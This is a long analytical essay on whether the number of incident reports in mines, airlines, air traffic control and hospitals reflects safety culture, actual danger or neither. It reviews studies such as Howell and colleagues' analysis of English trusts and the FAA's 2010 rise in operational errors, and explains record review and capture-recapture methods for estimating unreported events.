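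The study used compulsory reports. By law, mines must report events such as roof falls, explosions, floods, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes after discovery, even if nobody gets hurt. The study counted the 22,140 events without injuries as near misses, and about three-quarters of these were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face. Yorio and Moore acknowledged that mines may have left some events out, but a collapsed roof is much harder to hide than a wrong dose of medicine. The study therefore tests the warning view fairly directly, but it has little bearing on what a high number of voluntary reports means.

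The table shows how much the odds of a fatal accident change with each additional event in the previous year. The last column adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other three kinds of event.

| One more event in the previous year | Odds multiplied by | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
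| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The effects shrink after adjustment, mainly because larger mines have more near misses and more deaths. But ten more near misses in a year are still associated with about 22% higher odds of a death the next year.

Yorio and Moore calculated that about 83 near misses are equivalent to one disabling injury, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply, and 1.08 to the 25th power is slightly more than 6.63, so the study's own model implies about 25 near misses, or about 16 using the adjusted figures. Either way, a count that gives a near miss and a disabling injury the same weight is badly misleading.

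In the year before a fatal accident, mines averaged 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours of work, which is roughly a year's work for 100 people. In years not followed by a fatal accident, they averaged 0.18. The near-miss rate was almost seven times as high before a fatal accident, while the rate of injuries with lost or restricted days was only about twice as high.

Some of this difference probably reflects the type of mine. Nearly half of the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, which generally have no roof to collapse, and the analysis did not adjust for mine type. A high number of near misses may partly just identify underground mines, which are dangerous anyway. The study is therefore good evidence that mines with many rock falls are deadlier than mines with few, but weaker evidence that a particular mine becomes deadlier when its rock falls increase, which is what a manager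 watching the count wants to know.

Yorio and Moore also grouped the mines by the total working days lost or restricted through injury. After adjusting for hours worked, they found that mines with more than 100 such days had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the following year as mines with none. Mines with 16 days or fewer were no more likely to have a death than mines with none. This suggests that the least serious injuries are a poor warning of fatal accidents, though Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several others. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) draws similar conclusions for the mining industry, but it uses the same government databases, so it is not independent confirmation.

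### Fewer accidents and more deaths in Finland

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found that in Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, the rate of fatal accidents tended to be higher when the rate of non-fatal accidents was lower, although the relationship was statistically significant only in construction. This is the opposite of what we would expect if minor events and deaths rose and fell together. They took this as support for the idea that different types of accident have different causes.

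Dekker and Pitzer give the correlation as a very strong −0.82 and conclude that the fewer incidents a construction site reported, the higher its fatality rate. But the study compared national figures for the whole industry over 15 years, not individual sites, so a third factor could have affected both rates. For example, deaths in construction became more frequent as the volume of building work fell. Wright also objected that accident rates and economic figures cannot show what caused the accidents.

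Underreporting could also explain the result. Saloniemi and Oksanen warned that statistics on non-fatal accidents depend partly on the social process that produces them. In a slump, a builder afraid of being laid off may not report a sprained wrist, but nobody can leave a death out of the record. Recorded injuries could then fall while the work became more dangerous. If this happened in Finland, the study is weak evidence against common causes and instead supports the suspicion that a low count means poor reporting. The national figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

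### Incidents and passenger deaths on American airlines

Dekker and Pitzer also cite evidence that passengers run a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents. The evidence comes from Barnett and Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), which measured safety by the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. On US domestic jets, someone who took one flight every day could expect to go about 19,000 years before dying in a crash.

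For major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996, the correlation between this risk and the airline's record of less serious events was negative whichever events one counted:

| Events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

In these figures, the correlation is most negative for serious accidents and weakest for incidents. The figures do not support the idea that more minor events mean more deaths, but they also do not fit the rival view that the safest airlines look worse only because they report more. If that were so, the correlation should be most negative for incidents, which are the easiest to leave out, and weakest for serious accidents, which airlines must report by law and can hardly hide.

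The simplest explanation is chance. With a dozen airlines, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.58 to be statistically significant, and none of these is close to that. Fatal crashes are so rare that an airline's death risk over a few years depends heavily on luck. In rankings of the major US airlines over three overlapping decades, a different airline came first each time, and each of those airlines was in the bottom half in the other two periods. Even a perfect measure of danger would probably correlate poorly with such an unstable ranking.

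## The case that report counts cannot rank organisations

According to the third view, incident reports help an organisation learn what went wrong, but their number is poor evidence of either its culture or its danger. In *Another Look*, the San Francisco doctor Robert Wachter describes visiting hospitals that proudly present their reporting trends. Hospitals with more reports than last year say they have built a reporting culture, while those with fewer say they have fewer errors. Wachter complains that nobody can tell from the trend which hospitals are right.

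Supporters of this view can accept much of the other two, including that trust makes people report more and that near misses sometimes come before accidents. They object that too many other things also affect the count. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025) lists workload and the limitations of reporting software, alongside culture, as barriers to reporting. A maternity unit with an excellent culture but slow reporting software could easily have a low count.

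### Reports as a reason to investigate

Carl Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation's reporting schemes. In an airline, a report is a brief, often inaccurate message that prompts specialists to find out what happened. Hospitals adopted the forms and databases without aviation's long tradition of investigation, and treated the number of reports as an achievement.

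If a patient receives a drug meant for someone else, one report is enough to justify an investigation. Further reports of the same mistake increase the count but may add little information. Macrae points out that repeated reports of one kind of event suggest a strong culture of reporting but a poor culture of learning. If a nurse reports the same broken bed rail every week for a year, the hospital's count rises by 52, whereas a hospital that repairs the rail after the first report adds only one.

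The number of reports may fall because the problem has gone away, or because staff have grown used to it or tired of reporting it. When a hospital warns its staff about a danger, they look for it and report it more often. Macrae considers this terrible for statistics but very useful for learning, because the extra reports give investigators more to work with.

Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian specialist in patient safety, makes a similar case in PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011). Shojania thinks incident reports best suit rare and potentially catastrophic events, such as an operation on the wrong leg. The ideal system would resemble a telephone hotline, with investigators arriving within 48 hours, before witnesses forget what happened. In practice, the most commonly reported event in most hospitals is a patient's fall. In England, according to Macrae, falls made up about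 a fifth of 1.7 million reports. Because falls are so frequent and their risk factors so well known, Shojania would replace incident reports about them with a short checklist of facts.

Shojania also said that no incident data are useful in aggregate. That seems too strong, since later in the interview Shojania wanted hospitals to look for patterns across their reports. But hospitals can look for patterns in what the reports describe without treating the number of reports as a measure of anything. Howell and colleagues likewise suspected that the real value of the English reports was in the free-text descriptions. A research group that had analysed more than 50,000 such descriptions from primary care defended such analysis in *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, but agreed that hospitals should not simply aim for more reports.

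More reports also take more staff time. Wachter's hospital received about 20,000 a year, half as many as NASA's system was then receiving from all of American commercial aviation. Wachter estimated that each took 20 minutes to enter and another hour for managers and others to deal with. That comes to almost 27,000 hours a year, the work of more than a dozen full-time employees who could have been fixing some of the problems.

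### Reporting rates at 148 English hospital trusts

Howell and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether counts can rank hospitals, using 399,751 reports from 2011 from 148 trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. They expected trusts with lower mortality, happier patients and fewer legal claims to report more incidents, as the first view implies. The median trust made 5.87 reports per 100 admissions.

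They then compared these rates with other information about the trusts, including answers to the health service's annual staff survey. The table gives the rank correlations. A minus sign means that trusts with higher rates tended to score lower on the other measure.

| Compared with the trust's reporting rate | Correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths up to 30 days after discharge, relative to the number expected | −0.01 | No |
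| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | No |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 | No |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 | No |
| Staff had reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 | Yes |
| Trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Trust tells staff about incidents | 0.23 | Yes |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 | Yes |
| Trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | Yes |
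| Trust takes action to prevent further incidents | 0.13 | No |
| Trust treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 | No |
| Trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |

The mortality result means that a trust's reporting rate did not help predict its death rate, but reporting could still be related to safety. Most patients who die in hospital are very ill, and Howell and colleagues cite research in which this mortality index was only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care could have avoided. Two effects could also have cancelled out, since dangerous care would increase both reports and deaths, while a good culture would increase reports and reduce deaths.

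The question about seeing incidents tests the warning view more directly. If counts mainly reflected danger, trusts where more staff saw incidents should have received more reports, but the correlation was only 0.09. With about 148 trusts, that result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.07 to 0.25, so it shows only that any link was weak. The question is also an imperfect measure of danger, because alert staff notice incidents that others miss.

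A hospital's mix of work can also affect its report counts. Reports from pharmacies, and from obstetrics and gynaecology, were especially likely to describe events that harmed nobody. Howell and colleagues suggested that pharmacists catch many mistakes because they routinely check patients' medicines, but acknowledged that pharmacies may have more near misses. Either way, a hospital with a busy maternity unit may record more harmless incidents than one without, for reasons unrelated to its management.

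The paper is less reliable on litigation. Its abstract says that trusts with more legal claims per bed had significantly fewer incident reports, but its tables show no significant relationship, either in the simple correlation (p = 0.12) or after adjustment for staffing, mortality and other factors (p = 0.49). These results also do not support the discussion's suggestion that hospitals that report more have a stronger safety culture and so attract fewer claims.

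The only significant litigation result in the tables, however, was that trusts with more claims per bed reported more incidents that harmed patients. Howell and colleagues thought staff might report harm when they expect a patient to sue. A simpler explanation is that hospitals that harm more patients have more harm to report and more claims to pay. If so, reports of harm are some indication of danger even though the total number of reports is not. The paper recommends more research on reports of harm, but it concluded overall that reporting rates "should not be used to assess hospital safety".

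### What a correlation of 0.2 means

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.2 therefore corresponds to 4% of the variation, and the strongest correlation in the table, 0.26, to about 7%. The other 93% comes from other causes, such as the kinds of patients a hospital treats, or from chance and measurement error.

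Steve Sizmur, a statistician who analysed the staff survey, told HSJ that a correlation above 0.7 means two indicators share at least half their variation (*Analysis of staff survey data highlights "strong association"*). He was describing how staff's experiences of senior managers related to their views on error reporting. Survey answers can correlate closely with one another and still be only weakly related to the number of reports.

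Suppose we pick two hospitals at random and guess that the one with more reports has the better culture. If the correlation is 0.2 and the data follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, we will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If a regulator gave prizes for good culture to the ten hospitals with the highest reporting rates out of 100, about four of the winners would have a worse culture than the typical hospital. In a large enough study, a correlation of 0.2 can be highly statistically significant, which makes us more confident that the link exists but doesn't make the prizes any fairer.

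### Similar findings and a different conclusion

Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, had earlier studied 18 months of reports to the same national system from all acute hospitals in England. Hospitals that reported more had better staff survey results on safety culture and better risk management ratings from the body that handles negligence claims against the health service. As in the later study, reporting rates had no apparent association with mortality.

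Hutchinson and colleagues concluded that higher reporting rates went with a more positive safety culture. Battles and Stevens, in *Adverse event reporting systems and safer healthcare*, an editorial in the same journal, took this as a reason for hope, and England's patient safety agency used similar evidence to encourage reporting. Howell and colleagues found much the same pattern but advised against using the rates to judge hospitals. Their advice is compatible with Hutchinson's conclusion, because high rates can go with a better safety culture on average without being a reliable guide to any particular hospital.

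Hutchinson and colleagues also found that falls made up a smaller share of reports in hospitals with high reporting rates. If one hospital filed 200 reports, including 80 falls, and another filed 400, including 100 falls, most of the second hospital's extra reports would concern other events, many of which are probably easier to leave unreported than a fall. We would expect this pattern if high rates came mainly from fuller reporting, but a hospital that made many medication errors would show it too.

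Howell and colleagues say that the earlier study blamed low reporting for the lack of a link between reporting and poor outcomes. If that were the whole explanation, a link should have started to appear as reporting grew, but there was still none in the 2011 data. However, reviews of patients' records suggest that the system still missed most harmful events, so low reporting could still be part of the reason.

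Kaya, Ustebay and Nixon (2023), in *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting*, applied machine learning to English staff survey and incident data. Compassionate culture, violence and harassment, and work pressure all helped to predict reporting. This strengthens the case that working conditions and counts are connected, but it doesn't show how, because a model can predict the count without separating the effects behind it. For example, work pressure could raise or lower the count, since overworked nurses may make more mistakes and also have less time to report them.

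### Surveys that ask staff about reporting

In much of the research on culture and reporting, researchers ask staff about their reporting rather than counting reports. They often use the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, an American questionnaire now used in many countries. It includes two questions about reporting. One asks how often mistakes of various kinds get reported, on a five-point scale, and the other asks how many reports the respondent has filed in the past 12 months. The first roughly measures the reporting probability as staff perceive it. The second is closer to a count, since someone may file many reports either because they report most mistakes or because they see a lot of them.

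El-Jardali, Dimassi and colleagues (2011), in *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, asked both questions in a survey of 6,807 staff at 68 Lebanese hospitals. Eight of the ten culture scores had no clear relationship with the number of reports a person had filed. Each extra point for feedback about errors, on a five-point scale, was associated with 17% higher odds of having filed more reports, whereas each extra point for patient handovers and transfers was associated with 21% lower odds. These two results fit the idea, suggested by the earlier studies of nursing units, that some parts of culture encourage reporting while others prevent errors.

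When staff rated how often mistakes were reported, the link with culture was stronger. An extra point for feedback went with a rating 0.37 points higher, and organisational learning and teamwork between units also had clear positive links. So the respondents associated a good culture with a higher probability of reporting, but mostly not with more reports. This is roughly what the third view predicts, because the number of reports also depends on how many mistakes are made.

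Answers to the two questions can even rank staff groups in opposite orders. About 30% of quality and safety staff had filed more than five reports in the past year, compared with 6% of nurses. Yet the quality and safety staff thought mistakes got reported less often than the nurses did, perhaps because people whose job is to look for mistakes know better how many go unreported. A hospital that surveyed only its nurses would get a higher estimate of how often mistakes are reported.

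Surveys also tend to exaggerate the link between culture and reporting because the same person rates both. A nurse who likes the hospital may rate both favourably without having filed a report. El-Jardali and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tried to reduce it by keeping answers anonymous, but anonymity does not stop general satisfaction from influencing every answer.

American research also links feedback to reporting. Jonathan Burlison and colleagues at St. Jude found that feedback about reported errors was the part of safety culture most strongly associated with voluntary reporting, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Benefits When Hospitals Provide Feedback to Staff Who Report Errors*. Respondents were also more likely to report if they believed the hospital would improve its systems instead of blaming individuals. Richter, McAlearney and Pennell (2015), in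 *Evaluating the effect of safety culture on error reporting*, found that feedback and organisational learning were most strongly linked to perceptions of frequent reporting. Both studies rely on survey answers, and Richter and colleagues used the same American questionnaire that El-Jardali and colleagues translated. They are good evidence that staff value feedback on their reports, but they do not show that hospitals with good feedback have higher counts.

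*Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah* (2026) surveyed nurses in Saudi Arabia and found that those who had reported more than 21 events rated safety culture worse than most other groups did. Nurses who had reported six to ten events had about five times the odds of giving a better rating. The heaviest reporters may work where more goes wrong, or they may have lost patience after filing many reports to little effect. The estimate is very imprecise, as its p-value of 0.034 implies that the true odds ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to more than 20.

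### English hospitals in 2025 and 2026

NHS England now publishes reporting rates for individual trusts. A revised edition of its *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January, February, March 2025)* (2025) added the rates and warned against using them to compare trusts directly. The following year's edition, *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026), omits that warning but still cautions that a low rate may mean under-recording and a high rate may mean a more open culture.

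In the first three months of 2026, acute trusts reported between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. A hospital with 500 occupied beds would file about 400 reports in three months at the lowest rate and about 5,600 at the highest. Ordinary hospitals are very unlikely to differ nearly fourteenfold in danger, so differences in reporting must explain much of the gap. But those differences include everything from trust in managers to the design of the form. At the time, 75 organisations were using two versions of the national classification at once.

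The health service's position combines the first and third views. According to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events service data principles* (2021), the data reflect an organisation's recording culture but do not show whether it is safe. The claim about culture is open to question. NHS England thinks the growth in recorded events over the years probably reflects a better recording culture. Yet according to Patient Safety Learning, a charity, staff survey answers about feeling safe to speak up stayed much the same over the five years to 2025 and fell slightly in the final year. Staff may find it easier to record events without feeling any safer about raising concerns.

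People have sometimes ranked hospitals despite such warnings. Lampard Inquiry's *The Learning from Mistakes League supporting data* (2025) shows that one such ranking, the Learning from Mistakes League, used both the 2015 staff survey and data from the national reporting system. If the two kinds of data are as weakly related as they were in 2011, many trusts would do well on one and badly on the other, and their rank would depend heavily on how much weight the compilers gave each.

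### Whether a weak link is enough

Supporters of the first view can reply that the link exists, even if it is weak. In the 2011 data, all six significant correlations with staff answers had the sign they would expect. Trusts had more reports where staff said that managers encouraged reporting, and fewer where staff said that people were punished. Chance is a poor explanation for such a consistent pattern, even though the survey questions overlap. The correlation for the question about fair treatment, the closest to Reason's just culture, was only 0.07, but it too had the expected sign.

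They can also argue that the true link is stronger than it looks, because both measures are rough. The share of staff who said they had reported an incident in the past month had a correlation of only 0.18 with the trust's actual reporting rate, even though both concern how much reporting goes on. By comparison, the correlation of 0.26 for encouragement looks more impressive. If, for example, half the variation in the survey scores and half the variation in the reporting rates were noise, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of about 0.52.

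This is a good reason to believe that culture affects reporting, but it does not make the league table more accurate. A regulator has to rank hospitals by their recorded rates, which include noise. Averaging can reduce that noise when researchers compare large groups of hospitals, so Hutchinson and colleagues could find a real association that is of little use for judging a single hospital.

Extreme counts may be more useful than the overall correlation suggests. A large hospital that reports almost nothing is suspicious for the same reason as a busy ward with no reported drug errors in a month. An inspector could reasonably visit such a hospital first without assuming that a hospital ranked 40th has a better culture than one ranked 60th. The inspector might find frightened staff, a broken reporting system or an unusual mix of patients.

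Macrae writes that higher overall reporting reflects a better safety culture, but calls the number a blunt measure. In the PSNet interview, Wachter asked Shojania about a hospital whose reports had risen by 30% in a year. Shojania thought the rise was probably a good sign, because it showed that staff were engaged, but warned that they would become demoralised and stop reporting if the hospital did not fix the problems. A hospital where staff are beginning to trust the reporting system could therefore have the same count in a given year as one where they are giving up on it.

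## Telling a rise in reporting from a rise in events

Recorded errors by US air traffic controllers rose by 53% in fiscal year 2010. The FAA, which employs the controllers, attributed the increase mostly to more reporting, but government auditors thought controllers were also making more errors. The auditors had a second source of data, which helps explain the rise but still leaves a lot of doubt about its cause.

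### Controllers' errors in 2009 and 2010

Controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. When two aircraft came closer than that because of something a controller did, the FAA recorded an "operational error". Most of these errors were much less serious than one in January 2011 that led to an airliner and two military aircraft coming within a mile of each other near New York.

From 2006 to 2009, the FAA recorded between 1,234 and 1,391 errors a year. The count rose from 1,234 in 2009 to 1,887 in 2010 and was 1,895 in 2011. These figures come from *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

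The FAA gave much of the credit to a new confidential scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. An earlier audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012), describes how it works. A controller files a report online, and analysts remove anything that identifies the person. A committee with one member each from FAA management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight service then decides whether to accept it. If it accepts the report, the FAA cannot discipline the controller over the event unless it involved gross negligence or illegal activity. The scheme began in July 2008 and reached every facility by October 2010.

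Controllers certainly began to report more. In *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, Rosenkrans (2012) reports that NASA's system, previously the only independent programme that took reports directly from controllers, never received more than 1,689 of these reports in a year between 2001 and 2011. The new scheme received 8,474 in 2010, and growing danger could hardly have caused a fivefold increase. NATCA, the controllers' union, said in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that more than 60% of the 21,462 eligible staff had filed at least one report.

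But a confidential report did not automatically add to the official count of errors. About half of the scheme's event reports described events that were missing from the FAA's official database and therefore unknown to facility managers. The committees did not follow up on these reports, because asking questions at the facility would have exposed the controller. The scheme probably raised the official count only indirectly, for example if controllers who no longer feared punishment also told their supervisors more.

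In 2011 the scheme accepted 5,279 of these unknown reports, almost three times the official number of errors. Many may not have described the kind of error the FAA was counting, and several people may have reported the same event. Even so, the official count could have missed many errors.

The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that part of the national rise in reported errors reflected more actual errors. Its main evidence came from the centres that guide aircraft at high altitude, which had used automatic detection for years, so controllers there had little chance of hiding an error. Errors recorded at these centres rose from 353 to 489, a 39% increase that is far too large to be due to chance.

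### Dividing up the rise

Another part of the rise came from a rule change. Southern California's approach control facility had been allowed to let aircraft landing simultaneously fly closer together than normal. In 2010 the FAA's safety oversight service withdrew this permission because it considered the practice unsafe, and 147 landings were then counted as errors. The facility's count rose from 33 to 189, the largest increase in the country. Without those landings it would have risen to 42, an increase of 27%, well below the national figure.

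The table separates these landings and the high-altitude centres from the other errors. The third row is the total minus the first two rows and does not appear in the audit.

| Part of the count | 2009 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| Reclassified landings in Southern California | 0 | 147 | |
| All other errors | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |

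The other errors happened at airport towers and approach control facilities, most of which had relied on controllers to report their own mistakes. Yet these errors rose by almost the same percentage as those at the centres. If actual errors grew by 39% everywhere, the 881 errors would have risen to about 1,220 even with no change in reporting. Better reporting would then explain only about 31 of the 653 extra errors.

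That calculation assumes that errors near airports grew as fast as errors at high altitude. Nobody has shown this, and the two groups of controllers do different work. If controllers near airports made no more errors in 2010 than in 2009, better recording could explain all 370 extra errors in the third row, or 57% of the national rise. The FAA would then have been right that reporting was the main cause.

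The calculation also assumes that all 147 landings were in the 2010 count, that the 2009 count contained no similar ones, and that the centres judged errors by the same standard in both years. The last assumption is doubtful. The auditors listed better radar and voice replay tools as another cause of the rise, because they made it easier to establish that an error had happened. They also mentioned a new emphasis on catching pilots who repeat an instruction back incorrectly. If a controller misses such a mistake, the FAA may now record an error that it would previously have ignored. Either change could have raised the count at the centres too, because even when software flags two aircraft that get too close, a person still decides whether it was a controller's error.

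More flying does not explain the rise. The FAA also tracked the two more serious categories of error, in which aircraft kept less than 75% of the required separation. These rose 36%, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations.

The FAA later installed automatic detection at its approach control facilities and towers with radar, and said that this gave it ten times as much data on losses of separation. This helps the FAA's case, because if staff had been recording only about a tenth of the losses near airports, an increase in that share to 14% could explain the whole 42% rise. However, the new system also flags minor losses that nobody would have called errors before, so staff may have been recording much more than a tenth of the losses that counted as errors.

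Guzzetti, the official in charge of the audits, told a Senate committee that the reason for the increases was unknown (*FAA's Progress and Challenges in Advancing Safety Oversight Initiatives*, 2013). The FAA had made the comparison even harder in 2012 by replacing "operational errors" with "occurrences", which may include other losses of separation. Guzzetti's office calculated that the most serious errors might have risen from 55 in 2011 to as many as 275 in 2012, but warned that the data were too limited to be sure. A fivefold increase in one year is much more likely to come from new rules and new software than from worse work by controllers.

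### Serious events as a share of all events

In 2011 the FAA introduced a measure of risk that it hoped would not depend simply on the number of reports. The FAA's *Operational Metrics* defines it as high-risk losses per thousand losses of separation over 12 months. Panels of controllers and pilots decide which losses were high-risk. The FAA's goal was 20 or fewer per thousand, and in 2011 the rate was 24.5.

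The rate of high-risk events per thousand reported losses of separation can fall without anyone becoming safer. If 49 of 2,000 reported losses are high-risk, the rate is 24.5. If controllers report 500 more minor losses the next year and there are again 49 high-risk events, the rate falls to 19.6, and the FAA meets its goal without any reduction in high-risk events. If controllers instead report 500 fewer minor losses, the rate rises to 32.7.

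The rate can also stay the same when danger grows. If high-risk and minor losses both doubled, there would be 98 high-risk events among 4,000 losses, and the rate would still be 24.5 per 1,000.

The 2013 rise in recorded losses of separation between U.S. aircraft seems to have been at least partly a rise in reporting. According to Newsday's *U.S. airplane near collisions jumped in 2013, FAA reports*, recorded losses almost doubled, mainly because of low-risk ones, while high-risk events fell from 41 to 38. High-risk events per thousand recorded losses must therefore have fallen by about half, although their number fell by only three. The FAA attributed the increase in recorded losses partly to new detection systems and more reports from employees.

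The number of high-risk events per flight would be a better guide to danger than this measure, because that rate would not change if staff reported more minor events. One could still defend the measure as an incentive, since it rewards managers for getting staff to report minor events.

### What a second source of data adds

A second way of finding the same events could show why the hypothetical plant's reports rose from 20 to 42.

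Imagine that the plant also has inspectors who find half of all near misses, whatever the staff do. In the first year, with 100 near misses and a reporting probability of 20%, they find 50, of which staff have reported 10. The next year's figures depend on why the count rose:

| In the second year | Reports | Found by inspectors | Of those, reported by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture improved (70 near misses) | 42 | 35 | 21 (60%) |
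| Danger grew (210 near misses) | 42 | 105 | 21 (20%) |

The manager can now tell a rise in reporting from a rise in near misses. If the inspectors find fewer near misses and staff have reported a larger share of the ones found, reporting has improved.

To tell whether events have increased, analysts need to estimate what share of them people reported at both the start and the end of the period. Reported collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the US, mostly birds, rose from 1,770 in 1990 to 9,463 in 2012. A 2009 study for the FAA concluded that people reported only 39% of strikes. As Guzzetti pointed out, it is therefore unclear whether strikes or reporting increased. At 39%, the 2012 figure represents about 24,000 strikes. If people reported only 7% of strikes in 1990, there were about as many strikes that year, and better reporting explains the whole rise. If they reported 39% in 1990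 as well, strikes increased more than fivefold.

### Reviewing patients' records

Hospitals can check their incident reports against a sample of patients' records read by trained staff. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, did this for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in 2004. Nurses screened each record for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then read the records with at least one sign to decide whether there had been an incident. The review found 303 incidents, while staff had reported 54. Of 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient, the reporting system had picked up six, or 5%.

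The hospital sent more reports to the national system than most hospitals did, so it illustrates that a high count does not mean that staff report most events.

Hospitals did not always expect staff to enter some of the missing incidents, such as unplanned readmissions and many infections, in that system. The table uses the paper's figures and covers only the kinds of incidents that staff should always have reported.

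| Type of incident | Found by either method | Found by reviewers | Reported by staff | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 52 | 48 | 29 | 25 |
| Drug problems | 24 | 19 | 7 | 2 |
| Pressure ulcers | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| All such incidents, including others | 139 | 118 | 54 | 33 |

Staff reported 56% of the known falls but only 29% of the known drug problems. A hospital with many falls would therefore have more reports than one with the same number of drug problems, even if staff at both were equally open.

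*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) found an even larger gap at three American hospitals known for their safety programmes. Reviewers searched 795 patients' records for clues such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, then investigated whether treatment had injured the patient. They found 354 harmful events. Software that searched discharge codes found 35, and voluntary reports contained four. The software missed most of the harm even though it did not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

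Reviews are most useful for telling a rise in reporting from a rise in danger when someone repeats them. The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) did this for hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its report *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) gives the results of both rounds. In October 2008, care harmed 27% of these patients, and hospitals failed to capture 86% of the harmful events. In October 2018, the figures were 25% and 49%.

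In the second round, hospitals answered the inspectors' questions about 266 events. They had definitely captured 94 of these, or 35%, compared with 14% ten years earlier. If the number of events per harmed patient stayed about the same, a hospital's count of captured events would have more than doubled while slightly fewer patients came to harm. Without the record reviews, a manager might have taken the higher count as a sign of growing danger.

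Some of the improvement may come from a change in the question, though. The earlier figure, from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, covers incident reporting systems, while the later one also includes other surveillance. A hospital that tracked infections separately would look better in the second round even if its nurses reported no more than before.

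Staff also report fewer harm events than reviews find partly because they disagree with reviewers about what counts as harm. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, hospital staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, because they were known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. Fear of blame has little to do with such cases, so the whole gap should not be treated as evidence of a poor culture.

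Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the English study, two doctors independently judged 90 records and agreed on 81 of them, but on only 23 of the 32 in which at least one of them saw an incident. Their totals were almost identical, at 28 and 27, so a review may give a fairly reliable total even when the reviewers disagree about individual patients.

A more basic weakness is that reviewers can find only what someone has written down. If a nurse corrects a wrong dose before giving it, the record may not mention the near miss. A hospital that becomes more open may also keep fuller records, and reviewers would then find more incidents for the same reason that staff report more. Reviews are also slow and expensive, and by the time they happen, reviewers often can't learn more from the people involved, as *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* notes.

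### Estimating what both methods missed

Two incomplete lists of events can be used to estimate how many events are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in a later catch are marked.

Say that staff report 40 near misses and an automatic detector finds 60, with 24 on both lists. Staff reported 24 of the detector's 60, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of the events that the detector missed, their 40 reports are 40% of the total, which must be 100:

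40 × 60 ÷ 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different events, so about 24 escaped both.

The estimate is right only if the two methods are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the other. Obvious events usually violate this condition because both methods find them easily. Suppose each method has an 80% chance of finding each of 100 obvious near misses and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 subtle ones. Each list will contain about 90 events, with about 65 on both, and the formula will give a total of about 125 instead of the true 200.

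Sari and colleagues did not estimate how many incidents both their methods missed, but their figures allow an estimate. Multiplying the two methods' counts and dividing by the number of incidents found by both gives an estimated total. For all the incidents that staff should have reported, this is 118 × 54 ÷ 33, or about 193, compared with the 139 found. For falls it is about 56, close to the 52 found. For drug problems it is about 67, nearly three times the 24 found, but that figure depends on only two incidents that both methods found. It would have been 44 with three such incidents and 133 with one.

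Different detection methods often find few of the same events. *Identifying medication misadventures* compared four ways of finding drug errors and harmful drug effects in 133 hospital admissions, including record review and interviews with patients. Nearly 80% of the 106 events were found by only one method. This could mean that all four methods missed many more events, or that each method is good at finding a different kind of event. In the second case, the formula will give a total that is much too high. Classen and colleagues' figures from the three methods add up to exactly their total of 393, which suggests no overlap at all, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

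Confidentiality also makes it difficult to work out which entries on the two lists describe the same event. In the 2013 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General wanted the FAA to add losses of separation reported only through the confidential scheme to its official count. The FAA refused, saying in part that its automatic system already caught the vast majority. The auditors replied that this assumed an almost complete overlap, and that they knew of no attempt to match the two sets of data.

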